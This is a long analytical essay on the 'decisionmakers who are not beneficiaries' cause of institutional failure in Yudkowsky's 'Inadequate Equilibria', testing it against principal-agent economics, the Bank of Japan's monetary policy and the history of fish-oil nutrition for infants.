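# Decisionmakers who are not beneficiaries: a cause of institutional failure in Yudkowsky's "Inadequate Equilibria"

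## What the book claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is a short book about why societies leave some problems unsolved even when somebody already knows a cheap solution. Yudkowsky is a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which published the book. He starts by asking when a person should expect to do something unusually well. In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson sharpens the question to when a person may reasonably act as if they know better than the leading experts.

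The opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, describes two ways to judge whether you can do better than the experts. Under what Yudkowsky calls modesty, if hardly anyone manages a thing, you probably can't either, and feeling that you can is weak evidence because deluded people feel the same way. Yudkowsky instead defends predicting where experts will do well from what they are rewarded for. His example of a system that works is the stock market. A $20 bill that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station is probably a fake, since thousands of people have had the chance to pick it up. An obvious pricing error in a large company's stock is just as suspicious, because anyone who spots one can make a fortune by trading on it, the trading corrects the price, and nobody can veto the correction. This argument for trusting a system's results no longer holds if people can't profit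 from correcting an error, or if only one committee can correct it.

Yudkowsky gives the word "inadequate" a fairly exact meaning, which always involves a rate of exchange between something people spend and something they want. A part of society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people have already taken every obvious measure that would save that many lives for that money. It is inadequate at that rate if there is a convincing case that such a measure remains undone. The people inside an inadequate system may be clever and hardworking, but they compete so intensely for other things, such as publications or prestige, that they have little time or money left for the goal outsiders care about.

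### Three groups of causes

Yudkowsky explains this state of affairs in a two-part chapter named "Moloch's Toolbox". Moloch is an ancient god. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander took the name from an Allen Ginsberg poem and applied it to unintended coordination failures that everyone hates. Yudkowsky sorts his explanations into three groups.

Yudkowsky calls the first group of causes of institutional failure "decisionmakers who are not beneficiaries". It covers decisions made by "people who would gain little personally, or lose out personally," by doing what was necessary to help someone else. The second group is asymmetric information, where the decisionmaker cannot reliably learn a fact that someone else knows. The seller of a used car may know that it runs perfectly, but the buyer has no reason to take the seller's word for it, because the seller of a bad car would say the same.

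The last group involves Nash equilibria, a term from game theory for states in which each person is already making the best choice available, given what everyone else is choosing. Some equilibria are worse for everybody than others that would be just as stable. Yudkowsky's example is the classified-ads site Craigslist. If somebody built a better site, buyers would stay away because it had no sellers, and sellers would stay away because it had no buyers. Both would remain on Craigslist, even though they would happily leave together.

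Yudkowsky says he sorts the causes of institutional failure into groups "somewhat arbitrarily", and that he keeps to three because readers would forget a longer list. He puts cognitive bias under asymmetric information, arguing that if you can see a decisionmaker's bias but they have no reason to believe you, you have information they can't get. He admits that this argument is a bit silly. He uses the words "above all" to mark bad equilibria as the most important group, ahead of decisionmakers who are not beneficiaries.

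The boundaries between the causes are loose enough that Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2017), which praises the book's toolbox, restates the first one more broadly, as the absence of any way for people who notice a mistake to benefit from correcting it. Alexander's examples include startups that stay overpriced because sceptics cannot bet against them. But investors who overpay for a startup lose their own money, so the decisionmakers do have a stake, and it is the bystanders who lack a reward. Of the two definitions, only Yudkowsky's narrower one, which concerns the person who makes the decision, can be tested against particular boards, doctors and officials.

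The definition also does not require anyone to be wicked. In a footnote, Yudkowsky points out that researchers may be so busy pursuing more immediate rewards that they never consider a more useful project, rather than considering it and rejecting it for selfish reasons.

### The study that nobody runs

Yudkowsky first applies the phrase in a dialogue about infant nutrition. The speakers are a Visitor from a better-run world; a student named Simplicio, who blames everything on bad people; and Cecie, the "Conventional Cynical Economist", who does most of the explaining. Hospitals feed some infants intravenously, and the formula they used in the United States took its fat from soybean oil, which by Yudkowsky's account was killing some of the children.

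The Visitor asks why scientists have not settled the matter. Cecie answers that there are strong theoretical reasons to suspect the oil, and a few dozen small studies consistent with that suspicion, but no study big enough to bring confident agreement. Nobody runs one, Cecie explains, because the credit for a finding goes almost entirely to its discoverer. The most prestigious journals do not publish mere replications, and history books do not mention those who did them. The people who ran and funded a larger study would bear its cost and get neither fame nor fortune, while the infants would get the benefit. So researchers run many small studies, each with just enough subjects to count as statistically significant.

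In the Visitor's world the job has a reward attached. One scientist suggests an effect, two others confirm it without communicating, and the three bodies that funded them share the places of honour when the result comes out. The Visitor also sees a way around the missing study, which is to add up the small ones. For any possible size of the effect, call it θ, each study gives a likelihood, meaning the probability of seeing that study's data if θ were the true size. If the studies are independent and measure the same thing, their likelihoods multiply:

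P(D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ | θ) = P(D₁ | θ) × P(D₂ | θ) × … × P(Dₙ | θ)

Thirty weak results that point the same way can together be strong evidence. If they point in different directions, the product of their likelihoods is close to zero for every θ, and somebody should find out what went wrong. Cecie replies that this isn't possible on Earth, because a researcher who used unconventional statistics could not publish in the best journals and so would not get hired.

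Cecie overstates the case here. Medical journals regularly publish meta-analyses, which pool small trials, and for roughly normal data the standard method amounts to much the same multiplication. The point about credit is stronger, though Yudkowsky supports it with general knowledge of academic careers and not with any count of replications that journals rejected.

The Visitor keeps asking why, and the explanations move beyond the individual scientist. Researchers care about prestigious journals because university hiring committees do. The committees care because the people with the most interesting results send them to those journals, and a committee that gave equal weight to lesser journals would end up giving tenure to less prestigious people. An editor could require authors to cite replications, but authors with striking results might then go to a rival journal. Journals and universities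 are in the same position as the buyers and sellers on Craigslist, with everyone responding sensibly to everyone else.

Cecie says that whoever funded or ran the bigger study would gain little as things stand, and that a failure of coordination keeps things that way. Because nobody has run the convincing study, the few people who understand how the body handles different fats cannot get anyone else to believe them, which is asymmetric information. All three of Yudkowsky's groups appear in this example, in a causal order. An equilibrium among journals and universities removes the reward for confirming work, so the work isn't done, and those who know the answer can't prove it. Cecie therefore advises charitable donors against rushing to pay for the big study, since that alone would leave the rest of the system as it was. Cecie does grant that science has managed small shifts towards funding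 replication and towards preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect the data.

Elsewhere the book makes the same diagnosis more quickly, often in a sentence:

- The US tax system makes it cheaper for employers than for patients to pay for health care, so that companies choose what their staff will rely on when they fall ill.
- In an imagined furniture trade under strict licensing, a small circle of resellers buys and sells at a fixed margin. A cheaper factory would help their customers but would add nothing to the salaries of the people placing the orders.
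- A reformer who wants to open a hospital staffed by narrow specialists needs permission from legislators, most of whom would gain nothing personally by giving it.
- Job interviewers, the software engineer Alyssa Vance remarks in a footnote, rarely face any judgement on the quality of the people they accept, let alone of those they turn away. What incentive they have is to pick someone they would like to share a floor with.
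- A politician who calls the war on drugs stupid, to find out whether the public will now tolerate it, runs a grave personal risk and would capture very little of the benefit if the test succeeded.

These examples are illustrations and come with little evidence. They also differ in how much the decisionmaker stands to lose, which the common label obscures. The reseller would lose nothing by doing the right thing, so a little goodwill might be enough, but the politician could lose a career.

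### Why a missing reward is not enough

People fairly often do things for others without reward. If a lack of personal gain were enough to keep a problem unsolved, charities would not exist. Yudkowsky addresses this in "An Equilibrium of No Free Energy", the chapter before the toolbox, using a toy model of science that contains only researchers and grantmakers and in which a project needs one of each.

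Researchers in the model want citations, and there are enough researchers that someone will take any visible project offering at least two citations per day of work, such as 80 citations for 40 days. At first, the model's grantmakers are purely benevolent and will fund anything that yields at least one quality-adjusted life-year (a year of life in good health, or the equivalent) per $100. A project that would produce 1,000 such years per dollar but hardly any citations passes the grantmakers' test by a factor of 100,000 but fails the researchers' test, so it seems that nobody will do it.

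This failure is fragile, however. If one researcher is willing to give up citations, that researcher takes the neglected project, because it is the best one available and funding is ready. A second such researcher takes the next best, at perhaps 500 years per dollar. Each additional one removes the largest remaining waste, even though the other researchers are as indifferent as before.

Yudkowsky then supposes that the grantmakers want prestige, which he measures in "microHawkings", or millionths of the prestige of being associated with Stephen Hawking. They will fund anything that brings at least 20 microHawkings per dollar, so one of them would pay up to $50,000 for a full association with Hawking. A project now has to offer enough citations and enough prestige, regardless of how much good it would do. One well-placed altruist could fix the problem in the earlier version of the model but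 not in this one, because a selfless researcher would probably find no one to fund the work and a selfless grantmaker would probably find no one qualified to do it.

Among equally selfish people, the chance that someone acts depends heavily on how many are free to act and how many must agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in a hundred is willing to make the sacrifice, and that each person's willingness is independent of the others'. If 500 people are each free to take the project on, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. If only one official has the right to act, the chance is 1 percent. If two particular officials must both agree, it is one in 10,000.

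Those last two arrangements are roughly the ones Yudkowsky names when he asks why enormous losses go uncorrected. In one, there is a central bottleneck that nobody else is allowed to fix, as with the European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan. In the other, at least two parts of the system are broken at once. If neither is present, a decisionmaker with no stake in the outcome leaves an opportunity for someone else to do better.

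The two-sided version of the model rests on somewhat doubtful assumptions. A large field may well contain altruists on both sides, and then the project fails only if they cannot find each other. Yudkowsky does say that academia matches researchers to funders far less efficiently than the stock market matches buyers to sellers. The idea that grantmakers seek prestige comes from the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky adopts it provisionally for the example, but a few pages later he writes about real funders as if it were established.

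The Visitor also asks why none of the planet's seven billion people has stepped in to save the infants. Yudkowsky answers in his own voice that whoever did it would have to understand the science, care about strangers, look for the most good they could do, and be able to start a project from nothing. Since the problem was still there, he infers that everyone who met the whole description had found something more urgent. This inference assumes that such people would have heard of the problem. Still, it shows that his account depends on altruists with the right abilities being very scarce, as well as on deciders lacking a reward.

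### False cynicism

An explanation this flexible is easy to abuse, and in the chapter "Living in an Inadequate World" Yudkowsky gives an example using his own central case. The example is the theory that the infants die because their parents don't much care about them. It fits his first group perfectly, since parents and doctors make the decisions and infants get the benefits, and it is far simpler than any of Cecie's explanations. It also predicts that few parents will go to extraordinary lengths for their infants. But when only one hospital in the country supplied a safer formula, and could not legally sell it across state lines, some parents drove for hours every month to get it. Yudkowsky considers this enough to reject the theory.

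Yudkowsky draws a general rule from the example. The more of a failure one defect explains, the less is left for other defects to explain. A motive that would account for the outcome is therefore only a candidate explanation, and the next step is to ask what else would be true if people had that motive. People who skip this step will find inadequacy every time they look for it, whether or not it is there, which he compares to being blind. He made this mistake himself when he bet $25 at even odds that physicists would never find the Higgs boson, after experiments had ruled out 90 percent of its possible mass range. Polemics against string theory had led him to think that physics might not be sound enough to predict the particle. Physicists found it in the remaining tenth of the range, and he made no more bets of that kind.

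## Why deciders without a stake choose badly

Yudkowsky's check on cynical explanations is to ask what else would be true if people had the supposed motive, so the motive has to be precise enough to predict something. Two inequalities will do for this one. Let B be the total benefit of a choice to everyone it affects, and C its total cost to everyone. Society gains from the choice when

B > C

The person who decides does a different sum. They receive some share s of the benefit, whatever pay and praise r the choice brings them, and some satisfaction k from helping others. Against that they bear a personal cost c. They make the choice only when

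sB + r + k > c

Society misses an improvement when the first inequality holds and the second fails. A decider who bears little of C may also make the opposite mistake and go ahead with something that does more harm than good.

A small share of the gain can be enough to motivate a decider, because it only has to exceed the decider's own cost. For example, one millionth of a trillion-dollar gain is a million dollars.

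### With a contract and without one

The second inequality can fail in two different settings, and Adam Smith described both in the same part of *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations*. Some public works would greatly benefit a large society but would never repay the expense to any individual who built them, so Smith gives the job to the state. An external cost is the same situation, except that other people bear a cost instead of receiving a benefit. For example, a factory owner saves money by letting smoke drift over the neighbours, who have no contract with the factory and no say in how it runs.

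Smith's other example is the joint-stock company, whose directors manage other people's money. He did not expect them to watch over it with the "anxious vigilance" of partners watching their own. He also expected little of the shareholders, most of whom, he thought, did not pretend to understand the business and were content to take their dividend. The same rule explains their behavior, since a small shareholder who investigates the directors does all the work and receives only a small fraction of the gain.

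Edwin Cannan's *Editor's Introduction* shows that Smith added the section containing this passage for the third edition, which came out at the end of 1784. Smith had told his publisher in 1782 to expect "a complete history of all the trading companies in Great Britain". Economists often misdate the passage to 1776, the year of the first edition.

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, open with Smith's passage and turn it into a general theory. They define an agency relationship as a contract under which one person, the principal, engages another, the agent, to do something on their behalf and gives the agent some power to decide. Agency costs then have three parts:

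- what the principal spends on watching and steering the agent;
- what the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour, which Jensen and Meckling call bonding;
- the residual loss, which is the harm from decisions that still differ from what would be best for the principal.

Suppose the founder of a firm would like a grander office, which would cost the firm $100,000 and give the founder $40,000 worth of pleasure. A founder who owns the whole firm would decide against it, but one who has sold nine-tenths of the shares would bear only $10,000 of the cost and go ahead, leaving the founder and the other shareholders together $60,000 worse off. But people buying shares can foresee this, and they pay less for them. The founder therefore has a reason to offer audited accounts and accept limits on spending.

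In an agency problem the principal can, at least in theory, reward the agent for choosing well. But the factory's neighbours, who bear an external cost, have no price they can lower, so somebody else has to step in, usually a government that taxes the smoke, bans it or makes the owner liable for it. The officials who do this are themselves agents of the public.

Jensen and Meckling say that agency problems occur in all organisations, including government bureaus. They also say that a manager's failure to maximise a firm's value can be consistent with efficiency, because perfect supervision would cost something too. A system is inadequate in Yudkowsky's sense only if a cheap repair exists, and finding an agent whose interests differ from the principal's does not establish that one does.

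Smith was also too pessimistic about companies. He thought negligence must always prevail in them, more or less, but firms with scattered shareholders went on to dominate modern business. Fama and Jensen (1983) argue that such organisations survive partly because the people who propose and carry out decisions are separate from those who approve and monitor them. They find the same arrangement in nonprofits.

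In his review of the book, *Why Be Contrarian?*, Robin Hanson places Yudkowsky's argument in this tradition. He says the main reason to think a person can beat official advice is that there are what economists call "agency costs" and other "market failures". He considers the discussion excellent, though perhaps not especially original. He adds that a map can beat the official road signs, because the officials who put up the signs often placate residents who want less through traffic.

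### The trouble with paying for results

Even if a missing reward causes the problem, adding one is difficult, as Holmström (1979) shows in *Moral hazard and observability*. In his model the principal sees the result but not the agent's effort, and luck also affects the result. Because the principal can't see slacking and penalise it, he must tie pay to results, which leaves the agent bearing risk that somebody else could bear at lower cost.

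Holmström illustrates this with a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. With his numbers, an owner who could observe the effort would pay a flat 1/4 and get an effort of 1. An owner who observes only the running time x does best to pay (x/2 + 1/4)² and gets an effort of 1/2, so the machine runs half as long on average. Holmström also proves that any further information about what the agent did, however imperfect, can make both parties better off. Closer monitoring can therefore partly substitute for a bonus.

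A worse problem arises when a job has several parts. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) use the example of the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests did not cover, such as encouraging curiosity and teaching pupils to write and speak well.

Holmström and Milgrom's model mostly supports the opponents of test-based bonuses. In the model, teachers will do a certain amount of work without any bonus, and they care how much attention they give in total but not how they divide it. If the school pays even a small bonus for each unit of attention that shows up in test scores, teachers lose money by giving attention to curiosity, so they stop giving it any. A school that needs both kinds of teaching does better to pay a fixed wage and ask teachers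 to divide their time sensibly, even though the test measures basic skills accurately. More generally, the reward for one activity should be smaller the harder it is to measure the other activities that compete for the same attention.

People can also fake the part of their work that is measured. Holmström and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. Holmström and Milgrom suggest putting the measurable tasks into one job and the rest into another, with strong incentives only in the first, or restricting what employees may do on the side. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes how he moved from narrow models of performance pay to this broader view, in which firms rely heavily on instruments other than money.

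Paying central bankers bonuses is awkward because growth figures come out every quarter, while the inflation or financial crisis caused by a reckless boom may not come until the next governor is in office.

### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's main example of a decider without a stake is the Bank of Japan. For his report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", he needed an estimate of how fast a fully developed economy grows, and he declined to base it on Japan because he thought its monetary policy was deranged. A friend asked how he could know that, given that Japan also had an ageing population, few women in work and heavily regulated markets. Yudkowsky was relying on economics bloggers, particularly Scott Sumner, who argued that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. The theory is that too little money leads to too little spending, and firms then cut jobs and output because wages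 and debts are fixed in money terms.

Yudkowsky puts the loss at trillions of dollars. Investors could not profit by pointing out the bad policy, because share prices already reflected it, and trading on it would not have changed it. Only the Bank controlled the money supply. Its governors would not each receive a million dollars if the economy grew by a trillion, so in the rule's terms s was zero, even though B was enormous.

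Yudkowsky also mentions that the Bank resisted government pressure. This is a problem for the simplest version of his claim. Governors with nothing to gain or lose either way would presumably have given in, since that was easier, so they must have had some reason to refuse.

Scott Alexander suggests what it was in his *Book Review*. Central bankers mostly want prestige, he says, and their profession regards a small money supply as virtuous and a large one as irresponsible. He gives the governors these payoffs, in points that he describes as totally made up:

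| Policy | Economy booms | Economy collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Tight money | +10 | 0 |
| Loose money | +10 | −10 |

Let p be the chance of a boom under tight money and q the chance under loose money. Tight money is then worth 10p to the banker on average. Loose money is worth 10q − 10(1 − q), which is 20q − 10. The banker loosens only if 20q − 10 > 10p, which gives

q > (1 + p)/2

If tight money has a 30 percent chance of working, the banker will try loose money only when its chance is better than 65 percent. A loose-money policy with a 60 percent chance scores 2 points against 3 for tight money, so the banker rejects it even though it is twice as likely to work.

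The economy suffers equally in the two collapses, but the banker takes the blame for only one of them. This is an example of uneven blame, in which a decider is punished more for one kind of error than for another that does equal harm. The worse the existing policy is, the more an alternative must improve on it before the banker will switch. If tight money has an 80 percent chance of success, the alternative's chance needs to be only 10 percentage points higher, but if tight money has a 10 percent chance, the alternative's must be 45 points higher.

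Uneven blame is a harmful kind of stake. If the −10 were a 0, the banker would choose whichever policy was likelier to work. A banker with no reputation to protect and a little goodwill towards the public would do the same. Alexander's payoffs therefore explain why the Bank resisted better than the missing bonus does.

Alexander offers no evidence of what the governors privately thought, so his explanation remains a guess about their motives. They may honestly have believed that q was low. The Bank's critics also had some prestige, since Yudkowsky found that they included Nobel laureates. If uneven blame was the cause, the Bank should have loosened monetary policy once somebody else took responsibility. That fits what happened after Shinzo Abe campaigned on monetary policy and became prime minister, when a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. But a new governor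 who disagreed with the old ones would have done the same.

### What happened after 2013

Yudkowsky treats Kuroda's policy as a successful test of his own view. He writes that real output (output adjusted for inflation) grew by 2.3 percent immediately afterwards, after previously trending downward.

Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked this claim against official figures and found that real output had not been shrinking before 2013, apart from the fall in the global recession. It grew by about 2.0 percent in 2013, and Barnett saw no significant change in the trend after Kuroda took over, nor much effect on unemployment. The Bank of Japan was aiming for 2 percent inflation, but there was no substantial sustained inflation until 2022. Prices jumped in April 2014, but a rise in sales tax almost certainly caused that.

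Barnett complained that the book repeatedly uses this episode as proof that Yudkowsky can know better than the experts. He did not conclude that printing money was a mistake.

Sumner, who was already sympathetic to Yudkowsky, replied. On Econlib (2017) he had called Yudkowsky's imaginary dialogue with a central banker probably the best single introduction in the blogosphere to market monetarism, Sumner's own school of thought. He still believed that Kuroda's policy had raised real output for a time, but he thought "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive, because in the long run the quantity of money does not affect how much a country produces. He cited two signs that the policy had helped: share prices had risen, and unemployment was well below its level in the small boom of 2006. The slowdown in Japan's working-age population had also been lowering the country's natural rate of growth, so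 a flat trend might conceal a real improvement. Sumner concluded that Barnett had shown that Yudkowsky might be wrong, but not that he was. Barnett roughly agreed, and thought a modest benefit over several years was plausible.

A modest benefit would be much smaller than the one the book describes. Japan's economy produces very roughly $5 trillion a year, so a loss of $2 trillion would mean output 4 percent below its potential for ten years. The share prices are probably Sumner's best evidence because they reflect what investors expected from the policy itself, although a falling yen also raises exporters' profits when measured in yen.

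Yudkowsky's defenders can say that the Bank never loosened enough, as the missed inflation target suggests. This may well be true, but if the Bank never carried out the policy he wanted, its results can't confirm that he was right about it.

### Keeping the stake away on purpose

A more basic objection to the example is that central bankers do have something at stake. A governor becomes famous for presiding over a long expansion, but not for presiding over a slump. Central bankers do not receive a share of the money, and governments deliberately spared them the need to win elections.

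The reasoning is that politicians want employment to be higher than normal and can briefly raise it by surprising people with inflation. Workers and firms learn to expect this and set wages and prices accordingly, so the country ends up with higher inflation but no extra jobs. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff 1985) argues that society can do better by appointing a central banker whose goals differ from the public's, one who puts more weight on stable inflation relative to stable employment. People then expect less inflation and get less. But employment varies more when large shocks hit supply, so the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite extra weight.

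On this view, a decider can be appointed precisely because their interests differ from the public's. But this only partly defends the Bank of Japan. Rogoff's banker wants stable inflation, and so should dislike inflation that is too low as much as inflation that is too high. Given a positive inflation target, such a banker would have loosened monetary policy. Rogoff's argument supports keeping central bankers at a distance from politics, but not punishing them for errors in only one direction.

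Economists have also considered tying central bankers' pay to inflation. Lars Svensson discusses one such contract, proposed by Carl Walsh, in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*. In the simpler version of Svensson's model, a suitably low inflation target achieves the same result without a bonus, provided that the bank follows the target. In that version, the target also works better than appointing Rogoff's banker because employment varies less.

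Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), make the general case for officials whom voters can't remove. In their model, an official knows which of two actions is better, while the voters have only a hunch. The official wants to leave a legacy and also wants to stay in office. If the wish for office is strong, and voters won't learn how the decision turned out before the next election, an elected official does whatever is popular. Such an official has a large stake in the voters' opinion of the choice rather than in its results. Judges, meaning officials with secure posts, can follow their own views. They are also more likely to take the trouble to find out which action is better, so Maskin and Tirole conclude that highly technical decisions are best left to them.

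Maskin and Tirole build limits to this argument into their model. Some officials want different things from the public, and voters can remove them only if they are elected. Elected officials therefore do better than judges when officials care little about staying in office. If voters are likely enough to learn the outcome before the election, elected officials choose correctly even when they badly want to keep their jobs. Evidence from the United States confirms that elected and unelected officials behave differently, but it doesn't settle which are wiser. Maskin and Tirole cite work by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate showing that households pay less for electricity in states that elect their regulators. This could mean that elected regulators serve the public better, or that they please it now at the expense of later investment.

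Monetary policy is among the most technical of public decisions, and its effects take years to untangle, as the argument over Japan shows. By Maskin and Tirole's reasoning, it should be left to officials who, like judges, don't answer to voters. A country that accepts this also accepts that its central bankers may persist in a mistake for a long time. Their lack of a stake makes such a mistake possible but doesn't show that they have made one. Yudkowsky similarly says that economic theory gave him no reason to be surprised if the Bank of Japan was competent, and not much reason to be surprised if it wasn't. Hanson goes further, arguing that a reader can't tell which of two disagreeing experts is right just from knowing that institutions are broken.

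Yudkowsky examines monetary policy in a dialogue with an imaginary central banker. The banker's experts forecast inflation of 2 percent, while the prices of inflation-protected bonds imply less. Yudkowsky sides with the bond traders, who lose money when they are wrong. Sumner, writing on Econlib in 2017, thought events had proved the traders right.

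## What happened in hospitals and infant feeding

Yudkowsky takes several of his main examples from American medicine, where his explanation is easier to test than it is for the Bank of Japan. There was only one Bank of Japan, so nobody can compare it with a similar bank whose governors had more to gain. The United States has thousands of hospitals, and since 2008 the federal government has changed what they earn when patients come to harm.

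### Soybean oil and liver disease

Some newborns cannot digest food, often because they were born too early or had part of the bowel surgically removed. Doctors keep them alive with parenteral nutrition, a drip of sugar, amino acids, fat and vitamins into a vein. From 1972 the fat used in the United States came mainly from soybean oil. Many of these infants develop cholestasis, in which bile stops flowing out of the liver, and the liver may eventually scar and fail. *Impact of Parenteral Lipid Emulsion Components on Cholestatic Liver Disease in Neonates* (Guthrie and Burrin, 2021) cites a study of 6,543 infants on soybean oil. Cholestasis developed in 14 percent of those who spent two to four weeks on the drip, and in 85 percent of those still on it after 100 days.

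Yudkowsky blames the mixture of fats. Soybean oil is rich in omega-6 fatty acids, and most of its omega-3 is in a form the body has to convert before use. Too much omega-6 interferes with that conversion. Omegaven, a fish-oil emulsion that the German company Fresenius Kabi already sold in Europe, supplies omega-3 that needs no conversion.

The death rates in the book come from *Parenteral fish oil improves outcomes in patients with parenteral nutrition-associated liver injury* (2009), a study by the surgeon Mark Puder and his team at Boston Children's Hospital. They gave fish oil to infants who had developed cholestasis on soybean oil, and compared them with infants with the same condition who stayed on soybean oil.

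| | Fish oil | Soybean oil |
|---|---|---|
| Infants | 42 | 49 |
| Deaths | 3 | 12 |
| Liver transplants | 1 | 6 |
| Cholestasis reversed on the drip, among survivors without a transplant | 19 of 38 | 2 of 36 |

Deaths and transplants together come to about 10 percent in one group and 37 percent in the other.

### Fourteen years to approval

Kathleen Gura, a pharmacist at the same hospital, described how this came about in an award acceptance speech, which Scott Alexander quotes at length in Astral Codex Ten's *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story*. In 2002 Gura needed a drip for a child who was allergic to soya, and a colleague with European contacts told her about Omegaven. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, let the hospital import it within 48 hours. Puder was then feeding different mixtures to mice to find the cause of the liver disease. Gura asked him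 to humour her and try the leftover bottles, and the mice on fish oil stayed well.

She and her colleagues wrote almost 20 grant applications and were always told that everyone knew the fat was not to blame. Fresenius also declined to sponsor the research, so the hospital's departments paid for it.

In 2004 a surgeon at the hospital was treating a baby who would die without the drip but whose liver was failing on it. He asked Gura and Puder to repeat the mouse experiment on his patient. The FDA allowed it, Fresenius supplied the emulsion, and the child recovered. More infants then received the emulsion under "compassionate use", in which doctors give a seriously ill patient a drug that the regulator has not approved.

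Yudkowsky incorrectly writes that in 2012 the only American hospital able to supply the safer formula, Omegaven, was still in Boston. Texas Medical Center's *New drug helps reverse liver damage in preemies* (2018) dates the start of the Omegaven project at Texas Children's Hospital in Houston to 2007, and nearly 300 infants there received the formula over about a decade.

The drug was still hard to get. One Houston couple had twins who both needed it, but only one had a high enough level of bilirubin, the bile pigment doctors use to measure cholestasis, to enter the study. The parents had to hope that the other twin would get sicker, and he qualified after he did. As late as June 2018, FDA (2018) guidance required doctors to file an application for an investigational drug.

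The FDA could not approve Omegaven for general sale until somebody applied, which would normally be the manufacturer's job. Rough arithmetic shows why the manufacturer, Fresenius, held back. Yudkowsky says that about 1,000 American infants are born each year with too short a bowel, and that two-thirds of them develop the liver disease. A four-kilogram infant on the dose that the FDA later approved needs one small bottle a day, typically for about 14 weeks, so the whole country would use some 65,000 bottles a year. At a profit of $20 a bottle (an invented figure), Fresenius would earn $1.3 million a year, from which it would have to recover the cost of getting approval. The infants would get nearly all of the benefit. Of everyone in the story, the company fits Yudkowsky's first cause best.

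Gura and her colleagues began what she called a "media war" to change the company's mind. According to Alexander, Fresenius applied for FDA approval in 2012. The FDA approved Omegaven on 27 July 2018, eight months after *Inadequate Equilibria* came out. Texas Children's (2018) attributes the approval to more than ten years of work by staff at three hospitals, in Boston, Houston and Los Angeles.

Nobody paid these people to get a drug approved, but they did receive some rewards. *Curriculum Vitae* (Gura, 2021) lists several professional prizes, two patents on the treatment issued in 2017, and consulting for Fresenius from 2018, at two hours a month. The hospital owns those patents and a later one, *Treatment and Prevention of Liver Disease Associated with Parenteral Nutrition (PN)* (Puder and Gura, 2019). Hospitals often share patent income with inventors, so Gura and Puder may have made some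 money. But a patent was a distant prospect in 2004, when funders were turning them down, so the satisfaction of helping, k in the decision rule, probably did more to keep them going.

### Who held it up

Gura's account reflects fairly well on the FDA. The agency quickly gave permission to treat the first patients, and Alexander adds that it paid for a small trial in 2006. Yudkowsky's account, by contrast, leads readers to expect a regulator that fears blame for a bad drug more than blame for a missing one. Kevin Drum, on his blog Jabberwocking, considers Gura's speech poor evidence that the agency's bureaucracy was the problem.

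Alexander agrees that the staff behaved well but blames the law they administer. He argues that everything in medicine starts out forbidden, and that getting permission is so expensive that funders, companies and doctors all look like villains for not trying. In the rule's terms, he blames a high personal cost c rather than a small share s. Both lead to the same inaction, but a reformer would lower c by simplifying the application and raise s by offering a prize.

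The FDA may have been less accommodating about full approval. A petition to the White House, J.A. (2013), *Fast Track Approval Of The Drug Omagaven*, claims that the FDA insisted on a controlled trial and that Puder refused because some of the children without the drug would die. If so, the agency eventually dropped the demand, since it approved Omegaven without such a trial. The dispute could account for part of the six years between the application and the approval, which Alexander doesn't explain.

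The grant reviewers had no stake in the infants, but that may not be why they turned Gura down. They said the hypothesis was false, which was plausible. Guthrie and Burrin note that doctors had seen cholestasis in infants on drips before the drips contained any fat emulsion. Even a reviewer who would have earned a large bonus if the infants survived might have turned her down. Gura had evidence that she couldn't get the reviewers to believe, so this part of the delay belongs in Yudkowsky's second group, asymmetric information.

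### How much better was the fish oil?

The Boston study is weaker evidence than its striking figures suggest, because the infants were not randomly assigned to the two oils and their doctors knew which oil each one received. Alexander says the small 2006 trial was randomised and cut deaths fourfold, but the closest published figures are those in the table, which come from an unrandomised study.

The difference in dose is a bigger problem. In the two trials behind the approval, infants received at most 1 gram of fish oil per kilogram of body weight a day, while the earlier patients used for comparison received up to 3 grams of soybean oil. A lower dose of soybean oil may itself protect the liver. In an early study that Guthrie and Burrin cite, cholestasis developed in 10 of 18 patients on 3 grams of soybean oil and in 1 of 17 on 1 gram.

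Researchers have rarely compared equal doses of the two oils. In one blinded trial, infants who already had cholestasis received 1.5 grams of one oil or the other. Fish oil stopped the disease from getting worse but did not clear it. Bilirubin did fall faster in the fish-oil group once the infants began to feed normally. In another study, infants received 1 gram of either oil from the start, and neither group developed cholestasis.

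*Parenteral nutrition the scar remains* (gutsandgrowth, 2021) summarises a later comparison that is larger but has the same weaknesses as the first. Cholestasis cleared up in 65 percent of the 189 children on fish oil and 16 percent of the 73 on soybean oil. The soybean-oil records date from 1999 to 2012 and the fish-oil records from 2004 to 2018, so general improvements in care could explain some of the gap.

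FDA staff wrote in AAP News' *FDA OKs first injectable fish oil triglyceride emulsion for parenteral nutrition* (2018) that the trials could not show whether Omegaven was better than soybean oil, or even as good. The FDA approved it as a source of calories and fatty acids for children who already had cholestasis. The agency adds in its *Highlights of Prescribing Information* that nobody has shown that Omegaven prevents the disease, or that patients' results come from its ratio of omega-6 to omega-3.

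That second caution bears on Yudkowsky's explanation. Soybean oil also contains phytosterols, plant relatives of cholesterol. The gut normally keeps most of them out of the body, but a drip bypasses the gut. They then build up in the liver, where they may interfere with the control of bile production and flow. Fish oil has almost none, and it comes with added vitamin E. Guthrie and Burrin find no consensus on which component causes the damage and suspect that several do.

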